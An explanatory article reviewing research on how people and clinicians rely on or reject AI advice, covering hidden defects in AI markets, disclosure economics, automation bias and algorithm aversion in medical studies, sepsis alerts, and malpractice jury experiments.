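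Seeing accuracy scores made participants significantly less likely to pick defective systems in all three markets. Those who saw only names picked defective systems about as often as chance would predict. Participants who saw scores also got 1.2 more answers right out of ten than those who saw only names when three systems were defective, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were defective, they got 0.3 more, a difference that could have been due to chance.

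The score did not clearly change how often people delegated. For three defective systems, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase, and the share of participants who delegated every decision in a task rose by 16 percentage points. The score also did not improve the match between delegation and skill, since participants who would have done better to delegate were no more likely to do so. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the score mainly reduced the discrimination loss and left the reliance loss in place.

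Showing the score offset only part of the loss from doubling the number of defective systems, although Erlei and colleagues write that its benefit was large enough to offset the doubling. In their own regression, going from three to six defective systems cost participants without scores 39 coins a task, and showing scores recovered about 25 of them.

The researchers also report that people used the score much less well when nine systems were defective, choosing defective ones 55 percentage points too often. That figure can't be right, because even someone who uses the score perfectly will pick a defective system 75% of the time, so the excess can't be more than 25 points. If the researchers measured from 25% by mistake, participants chose defective systems about 80% of the time, only five points above the unavoidable 75%. Participants would then have used the score nearly as well as anyone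 could, and it would have failed because it carried so little information in that market.

### Refusing a system known to be good

Participants who saw both accuracy and data quality could identify the one good system in every pool, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. They still got three more answers right out of every ten than people in the same market who saw only names. Over the whole experiment, however, they earned 147 fewer coins (about 18%) than they would have by always delegating. This implies that they were right on only about half of the decisions they made themselves, little better than chance.

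Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason, but their data do not support it. All participants rated their willingness to take risks on a scale from 1 to 10, and these ratings did not significantly predict delegation. If anything, people who were more willing to take risks delegated less, whereas they should have delegated more if risk aversion were the reason. However, the analysis pooled all the groups, so it does not directly test this explanation for the 30 people with full information.

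The payments are a stronger reason to doubt that risk aversion explains the refusals. Every decision paid either 30 coins or nothing, so the options differed only in the chance of winning. People should prefer a 90% chance of 30 coins to a 55% chance, whatever their attitude to risk. Dislike of unknown odds doesn't explain the refusals either, unless people distrusted the displayed figures more than their own ability to spot skin cancer.

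Erlei and colleagues also suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as explanations, but they measured none of these. People who said they were more familiar with a task delegated less, which is consistent with overconfidence but doesn't establish it.

The experiment also can't show how people respond to tail losses, because payments were all-or-nothing and the worst result of any decision was missing out on ten pence. Unlike the rare fault in the imaginary hospital's program, the defects in these systems caused failures 85% of the time, so a few bad answers were enough to raise suspicion.

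The participants were also lay people, who rated their familiarity with skin cancer diagnosis below 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. With three defective systems, choosing one with a high score gives 81% accuracy, so a lay person should delegate, but a specialist who is right 85% of the time should work alone. Specialists also usually see the AI's recommendation before deciding, and may have to answer for a mistake.

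### Why sellers don't reveal everything

In the experiment, the researchers decided what buyers could see. In a real market, sellers decide this, apart from what the law requires them to disclose.

The classic account of the danger is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after the American word for a bad used car. If buyers can't tell good products from bad, they will pay only what an average one is worth to them. That price may be too low for the makers of good products, and if they leave the market, average quality falls.

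With the experiment's numbers, a good system answers correctly 90% of the time and is worth 27 coins per decision to a buyer with no other way of answering, while a defective one is worth 4.5. If three in ten systems are defective, the buyer will pay up to 20.25 coins for a system picked at random. If six in ten are defective, the limit is 13.5. At a supply cost of 15 coins per decision, makers of good systems could stay in the market in the first case but not in the second. Once they leave, only defective systems remain, and buyers will pay at most 4.5 coins. Buyers would have paid more than 15 coins for a good system, but no maker could prove that it had one. Erlei and colleagues kept the sellers and the cost of delegating fixed, so they tested how buyers respond to hidden defects, not whether good sellers leave.

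A second argument suggests that the problem should go away without intervention. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, nearly all of them will. Suppose five makers sell scan-reading programs that fail on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 scans in every thousand. If none of them publishes its failure rate, hospitals will assume the average, which is 3. The best maker therefore gains by publishing. The other four now average 3.5, so the second-best gains by publishing too, and then the third and the fourth. Only the worst maker stays silent, and hospitals can infer its failure rate from that.

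By this reasoning, the maker in the earlier example made a mistake by publishing only 300 of its 3,500 clean tests, and a hospital would be right to suspect that the unpublished tests were not clean.

The argument holds only if buyers can check the claims and treat silence as bad news. If buyers can check only some claims, makers disclose only those. Suppose makers can prove an accuracy score but not the quality of their data. Every maker with a high score publishes it and buyers infer a low score from silence, but a third of the defective systems still pass as good. Voluntary disclosure then leaves buyers with the same information as the participants who saw only accuracy scores.

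It also needs makers who know the quality of their own programs. By the rule of three, a maker needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that its program fails on fewer than one scan in a thousand, and a small company may never have run that many.

Makers who do know about a defect may have reasons to keep quiet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk said companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know about risks if they aren't protected from liability. Companies may also worry about competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that details of a company's unreleased models could reveal its strategy, and proposes giving these details to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Some details could also help people misuse a system.

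Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding a record of failures, though fear of lawsuits is still a reason to do so. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. An AI maker could similarly publish how often its program failed, and on which patients, without revealing how the program works.

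Erlei and colleagues review evidence from other markets suggesting that compulsory disclosure often helps. When food labels were voluntary, mainly the makers of healthier foods used them, and compulsory labels changed what people bought. But public report cards led some healthcare providers to select their patients, which improves a provider's figures without improving its care. An AI maker could similarly choose easy test cases.

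### Knowing the average but not the weak spots

So far, the hidden differences have been between systems. But even when a system's overall score is honest and accurate, a user may not know where that system fails, as with the doctor and the faint shadow. Gans (2026) models this problem mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered points the system knows the right answer, and between them it has to estimate. For a task at distances a and b from the nearest known points on either side, the expected squared error is:

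σ² = ab / (a + b)

This is zero at each known point and largest halfway between two of them. Using the system is worth 1 − σ²/q, and not using it is worth zero. Here q is the amount of error the user can tolerate, so it is small when mistakes do serious harm.

Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres long, with an average of 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can accept an average of up to 6 metres would approve the bridge based on the 5-metre average, but should refuse it because the average they would experience is too high.

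The average error within a span is a sixth of its length, so the 6-metre limit corresponds to q = 1. A user who has to take the whole bridge or none of it expects to lose 0.13 per task (1 − 6.8/6) and is right to refuse. If the spans were marked, the same user could cross the short ones and avoid the rest, for an average gain of 0.13 per task (0.2 × (1 − 2/6)), even though the system itself would be no better.

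When the known points fall at random, with λ of them per unit of distance, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap containing a task has an average length of 2/λ. A user who can't tell the gaps apart should therefore use the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Adding known points shortens the average gap but doesn't make the gaps more even. If engineers doubled the number of supports on the bridge, the spans would be 1 and 4 metres, and people would still spend 80% of their time on the long ones.

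The gap between the error measured in tests and the error users experience depends on how users' tasks are distributed. Gans assumes that these tasks fall evenly along the line, while a typical test samples each span equally. If people mostly bring common tasks, and developers have trained the system most heavily on those, users may encounter fewer errors than the test suggests. A hospital would need to compare its own patients with the test cases to know which situation applies.

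*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) supports the central point that users gain more from knowing where a system is reliable than from knowing its average accuracy. In its experiment, 272 people judged from personal details whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI's recommendations were right in 80% of the 40 cases.

| What participants received | Right answers |
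|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
| Recommendation and the overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and the AI's confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. They also scored slightly higher than the AI's 80%. The improvement was small, partly because Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which half of the AI's mistakes came with a misleadingly high confidence or accuracy figure. Compared with people who saw only the AI's recommendation, both groups were more likely to follow it on those mistakes and less likely to follow it on mistakes that came with a low figure. Misleading information about weak spots can therefore cause over-reliance.

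Gans also considers users for whom one large error is worse than several small ones. He adds a penalty that rises with the square of σ²/q, multiplied by a constant φ. Suppose system H has a lower average error than system L (m_H < m_L) but a higher average squared error (v_H > v_L), because its failures are more extreme. H is the better choice only when q is above:

q* = φ(v_H − v_L) / (m_L − m_H)

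A user with more at stake, and so a lower q, should choose L. The imaginary hospital faced the same conflict between average and tail, so two well-informed users can reasonably prefer different systems. To tell which system suits them, users need to know how large the bad errors are as well as the average.

Someone who lacks this information can learn from experience, but only about the tasks they try. In the trap Gans describes, a cautious user avoids the tasks on which the system once failed, or might fail, and so gets no evidence about them. If a later version handles those tasks well, the user has no reason to notice and may go on refusing good advice indefinitely. Improvements on tasks similar to those the user already delegates are easier to discover, because success on one task is evidence about similar ones. Discovering other improvements requires testing the system on tasks where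 it used to be unsafe. A hospital can do this on old scans with known outcomes, without putting a patient at risk.

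## Clinicians who follow wrong advice and ignore right warnings

The buyers in Erlei and colleagues' market knew little about skin cancer, so they had little to check a system's answer against. Doctors can check it against their training, their colleagues' opinions and the patient, and regulators rely on them to do so. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. It calls the assumption behind this advice fragile because clinicians are already short of time and attention.

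Research on that assumption has produced opposite results. In experiments with invented patients, doctors often follow wrong advice. In hospitals and clinics, they dismiss most of the warnings on their screens and sometimes stop opening AI tools altogether. But the two settings are very different. Researchers can plant dangerous errors in invented cases but not in real care, and doctors working on invented cases aren't interrupted while other patients wait.

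### A classification that the patients contradicted

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice that an AI's labels were meaningless. They ran two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The AI labeled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

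The labels were unrelated to the outcomes. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients in both groups recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they didn't. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the percentage-point difference in recovery rates with and without the drug, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

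| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

If the doctors in the first experiment had treated the "low sensitivity" patients as often as the others, about five more of those 30 patients would have recovered. The task didn't penalise treatment, so even doctors who believed the labels had reason to treat everyone, unless they were worried about side effects.

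Vinas and colleagues conclude that the doctors failed to learn from the evidence, which is more convincing for the second experiment than for the first. In the first experiment, a doctor who treated patients at the average rates gave the drug to about 27 people in one group and 17 in the other. With groups that small, the difference between the two recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so most doctors could not have used their own results to rule out a real difference of 20 points. Doctors who began by trusting the labels therefore had some excuse for still trusting them at the end.

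In the second experiment, doctors had no such excuse for believing that the drug worked. The average doctor saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. The two ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may therefore have rated the drug by that percentage and ignored the patients who recovered without it.

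The labels made this mistake harder to discover. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so learned little about how such patients did without the drug. A doctor who follows every recommendation never sees what the alternative would have done, just as Gans's cautious user learns nothing about the tasks they avoid.

The doctors had no information about the AI's testing. Vinas and colleagues think the doctors probably assumed that someone had validated it, and accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable for those who knew nothing about the disease. A lack of information seems to have led these doctors to trust the AI, whereas it led the imaginary hospital to refuse a program. In the first experiment, how reliable the doctors said the AI was did not predict how often they gave the drug or how closely they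 followed the labels.

### Errors planted in the advice

Other experiments use real diseases and plant errors in the advice. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint in which 225 physicians read case descriptions from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain conditions. The researchers steered some of the AI advice towards a harmful choice. Of the physicians' decisions that this advice targeted, 49.4% were harmful, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound.

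Only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. Yet physicians avoided the harmful choice about half the time, so many of them must have rejected some of the advice without suspecting the adviser. Someone who steers advice on purpose can pick the errors that doctors are least likely to catch, so the 49.4% figure doesn't estimate how often doctors accept ordinary mistakes.

A 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six invented cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered unaltered recommendations, and the rest were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult them, according to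 NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice was altered in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have alone.

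That comparison matters because doctors and AI systems often make the same mistakes, as the endoscopists and their tool did. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see a wrong AI suggestion made a first diagnosis that matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In another group of consultations, where the AI's suggestions were hidden from physicians, their first diagnosis still matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 (40%). This suggests that most of the 29 errors would have happened anyway, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

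Experiments also plant far more errors than users of a good system would expect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions. All the groups also made mistakes on roughly one mammogram in five when the suggestion was right, so the same people were rejecting good advice.

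Evidence from real care is scarcer. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The acceptance rate is lower than in most of the experiments. Clinicians could read the trace themselves, and they had years of practice with the machine and knew the mistakes it made.

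In a later trial, researchers tried to give doctors some of that knowledge. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which again contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy score from three other language models, shown with a green, amber or red light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't separate the effect of the overall figure from that of the case-by-case signals, but Behzad and colleagues' experiment suggests that the signals accounted for most of the improvement. The signals will be least useful where several models make the same errors.

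### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Many designers hope that doctors will catch more errors if the AI explains its reasoning. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang et al., 2025) tested this on 257 medical students in China. The students chose one of five drugs for each of 15 exam-style cases, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Some saw one recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. Half of each group also saw an explanation.

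Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. A language model explains right and wrong advice equally fluently, so the explanations made both more persuasive. The last column of the table below weights these two effects by how often the AI was right.

| Advice | Students right when AI was right | Students right when AI was wrong | Students right overall |
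|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68% |
| One drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 68% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70% |
| Following the AI every time | 100% | 0% | 73% |

Khanna and colleagues describe the students as over-reliant. Judging by how far students shifted their stated probabilities, those who saw explanations treated the AI as 88% accurate on cases it got right and 79% accurate on cases it got wrong. But every group did worse than a student who always followed the AI would have. The students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test without AI, so following the AI in most disagreements was sensible, and the explanations made them more likely to do so. Overestimating the AI does little harm when the only choice is which drug to pick, but it does more when a doctor must decide whether to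 treat now or order another test. The students who saw explanations were also more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong.

Based on the figures for all students, explanations improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 44% of the time, assuming the gain when it is right and the loss when it is wrong stay the same as in these figures. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. With this AI, explanations would do more harm than good if a mistake on the cases it got wrong were more than about three and a half times as harmful as a mistake on the others. That could easily be true of a system that does well on routine patients and badly on unusual, dangerous ones.

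Explanations also harmed the students who least needed the AI. Of the students who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, 36% ended with the right answer when the advice had no explanation, compared with 21% when it had one. Skilled students who were suitably unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, a small loss overall.

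Showing probabilities alone gave students some protection against wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities without an explanation were right in 18% of cases, compared with 10% for those who saw one drug. Adding an explanation removed most of that advantage. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high or the user's skill is low. Showing them when confidence is high would leave the AI's confident errors as persuasive as before.

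### Doctors who improved on bad advice

Critical care physicians did much better than the students when given worse advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first compared an AI's recommendations with the care that 6,928 patients had received for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. In an experiment, the researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions to make.

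Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by following every recommendation. Another group received less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, and chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite but weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case and adapt the treatment. These physicians treat sepsis in their work, whereas Vinas and colleagues' doctors had never heard of the disease they were treating. They could also change part of a treatment plan, while the doctors in the other experiment could only give or withhold the drug.

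The timing of advice also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before thinking about the case. Physicians did too, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study saw the label first. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study had to give their own answer first and often gave it up anyway, so committing to an answer doesn't guarantee independence.

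Physicians can also fail to benefit fully from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half the physicians use a chatbot. Access to the chatbot made no significant difference to their scores, although the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians had to question the chatbot themselves, so some of the gap may come from what they asked rather than from distrust of its answers.

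According to *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. Refusing advice also protects experts when the advice is wrong, so this aversion does not make them worse users of AI in general.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospital prescribing software was warning doctors about allergies, doses and harmful drug interactions long before language models existed. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts, depending on the study.

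Many alerts concern risks that the doctor already knows about and has accepted, so a high override rate is not in itself a sign of under-reliance. *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018) examined 2,448 overridden alerts and classified 81.6% of the overrides as appropriate. But actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. By those figures, inappropriate overrides were under a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of the harm. A hospital would do better to remove the alerts that doctors rightly ignore than to simply tell doctors to override less, which would mostly add work.

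Sepsis alerts became the best-known AI example of the problem. Epic, a large American maker of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases.

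About one in eight stays that the model flagged involved sepsis. Someone who dismissed every alert would have been right seven times in eight, but missing sepsis can kill a patient and checking takes minutes, so checking could still be justified. However, clinicians had often found the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. The study evaluated the alerts and not how clinicians responded to them, but it shows what they would have learned by checking every one.

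In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Hospitals have also adopted other systems, including the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University, which prompts a clinician to assess each flagged patient and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. In a 2022 study of its use in ordinary care at five hospitals, Katharine Henry and colleagues found that TREWS flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Physicians or advanced practice providers evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts.

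When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than other flagged patients with sepsis. A companion study by Roy Adams and colleagues found that confirmation within three hours was also associated with in-hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment. Neither study was randomized, and the adjustment accounts only for differences the hospital had recorded. Clinicians probably confirmed the clearest cases fastest, and those patients may have gotten antibiotics sooner even without an alert.

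A wider review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, also finds that AI built into the clinical routine does better than AI that only sends passive alerts. One of the built-in systems guided emergency care for 6,848 American patients with pneumonia, whose odds of dying within 30 days fell by 38%. Such systems may do better because they give the doctor a specific action to take, such as approving an order, while an alert often leaves the doctor to work out what it means.

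### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Clinicians can also refuse advice by never asking for it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested the SHAKED tool in a busy emergency department for four weeks. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate and the researchers found no adverse events, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

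Use also fell within shifts, with the odds that a physician would open the tool dropping 28% for each additional hour. At that rate, a physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 13% chance seven hours later. Physicians kept using it more for some decisions than for others, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors may also have stopped using the tool because the department filled up or because they faced more routine decisions later in the shift. It also isn't clear that they were wrong to stop. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. A physician who saw no benefit had little reason to keep using it. But a physician who opens the tool only for cases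 that seem difficult will never see its advice on difficult cases that seem easy.

### Red, yellow and green in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had the same difficulty with its first language-model tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* reports that clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (46.8%) between July and September 2024. Use grew over the three months, unlike in the emergency department, but varied widely between clinics. By September it was 80.6% in one clinic and about 41% in another.

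That version waited for clinicians to ask for help. Its successor, AI Consult, ran in the background and checked the record at key points in every visit, such as when the clinician entered a diagnosis or a prescription. It then showed one of three colours:

- Green meant that the AI had no concerns.
- Yellow meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore.
- Red meant a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician had to read the warning before going on.

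The clinician still made the decision and could keep the original plan after reading a red warning.

In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, published a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. The software also generated warnings for the second group but hid them, so the researchers could see how often each group finished a visit with a red warning still in force. At first, both groups did so in more than a third of visits. The group that could see the warnings reduced this to about a fifth after managers began coaching staff and following up on how they used the tool, while the other group did not improve.

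Independent physicians then reviewed the records of more than 5,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down, and an AI that prompts for missing details can improve the notes more than it improves the care. OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the study.

Among patients the clinics contacted afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a trial would need roughly 24,000 patients in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. Penda and PATH, a nonprofit health organisation, set up a further randomized trial to measure patient outcomes directly.

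Clinicians with AI Consult also came to trigger fewer red warnings. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from about 45% to 35%. They seem to have learned what would trigger a red warning and corrected it in advance. This is a rare case of clinicians learning from an AI in daily work. Quick feedback probably made it possible, because a clinician who changed a prescription could see the colour change within moments. But the colour reflected the AI's assessment, not the patient's recovery, so clinicians who learn to avoid red warnings will learn the AI's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

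### What experience teaches about rare failures

Most clinicians learn about an AI system by using it, and people who learn this way tend to give rare events too little weight. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 units and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 units. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble. Other students could learn the odds only by pressing two unmarked buttons, as often as they liked, to see sample outcomes before choosing. Of these, 72% chose the gamble.

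Small samples are part of the reason. The typical student pressed each button only seven or eight times, about 15 presses in total, and a one-in-ten loss has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. In a 2009 review, Hertwig and Erev called the difference the description-experience gap. People often give a rare event too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it from experience.

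If an AI makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 recommendations, 82% of doctors who have each seen 200 recommendations will have seen no such error. They may come to believe that the system makes none, and so drift into automation bias. The other 18% will have seen at least one error in 200, which is at least five times the true rate, and may give up on the system, which is algorithm aversion. The two groups can reach these opposite views even though they use the same program and both judge it honestly by what they have seen.

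With alerts, the rare event is the useful warning. If one alert in 38 is useful, as with Epic's first model, a doctor who has seen 20 alerts has a 59% chance of never having seen a useful one. Such a doctor will learn to dismiss alerts because doing so has always turned out fine, which is also why the first doctor learned to accept recommendations. The habit that users form therefore depends largely on how often a system gives advice or warnings and how often these are right.

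Feedback makes the problem worse because doctors usually see the common event, a false alarm, but often don't see the rare one, harm after they dismiss a correct alert. They recognize a false alarm within minutes, when the patient turns out to be well. After a wrongly dismissed alert, the patient may get worse two days later on another ward, where staff may attribute the decline to the illness. Even prompt and complete feedback is not always enough. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study learned every patient's outcome immediately, but they saw the outcomes one at a time and didn't compare the right groups.

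A heavy workload pushes doctors towards whatever takes the least effort, which depends on how the software is designed. If a recommendation is already on the screen, accepting it is easiest. If an alert blocks the screen, dismissing it is quickest, and a tool that the doctor has to open is easy to leave closed. A tired doctor might therefore accept a wrong diagnosis, dismiss a correct warning and ignore a useful tool on the same evening, without trusting AI any more or less. Fear of blame, including malpractice suits, can lead doctors either to follow AI advice or to reject it.

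Telling doctors the failure rate would lead them to rely less on their own experience and more on the stated odds, but the effect of a single figure in a training course may not last. Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez found in 2011 that people given both a description of the odds and repeated feedback chose much as people did with feedback alone. Information attached to each case, like the coloured lights in the trial with ChatGPT, is more likely to influence doctors despite their daily experience. So is withholding advice in doubtful cases, if the system can recognise them.

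Hospitals could also give radiologists more experience of the AI's errors. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage, and screeners find out at once whether they missed one. A hospital could similarly mix old scans that the AI got wrong into a radiologist's normal work, and tell the radiologist after each one that it was a test. The radiologist would then see in a month the kinds of failure that might otherwise take years to appear. The hospital would have to keep such tests infrequent, or radiologists would come to think the AI fails far more often than it does.

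## A radiologist who disagrees with the AI, and the jury

A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The physician wants to give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, but must first rule out bleeding in the brain, which the drug would make worse. An AI program flags the CT scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees no bleeding and reports that the scan is clear. The physician gives the drug, but the AI was right, and the patient is left with irreversible brain damage.

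A missed bleed harms the patient just as much whether or not the AI flagged it. For the radiologist, a missed bleed may be worse if the AI flagged it, because the patient's lawyer can tell a jury that the software detected what the radiologist missed. A radiologist who fears this outcome may make choices that don't suit the patient.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues used this invented case in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people each read one of two versions. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. In both versions, the radiologist wrongly reported no bleed. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, meaning the care,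 skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in such cases.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of duty when the radiologist did a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist did two. The difference of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33.

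The second reading didn't help this patient. It might help others, because a radiologist who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer should be less prone to automation bias, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes. But the experiment didn't test accuracy, so a hospital could spend radiologists' time on second readings that protect them in court without catching more bleeds.

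### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The same research group had published a larger experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged a missed brain bleed and 682 judged a missed lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case. The table gives the share who sided with the patient or their family.

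| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors knew that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors knew that 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Bettelheim (2026) drew on these results in the Axios report *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, warning that doctors might order costly and possibly unneeded tests to protect themselves.

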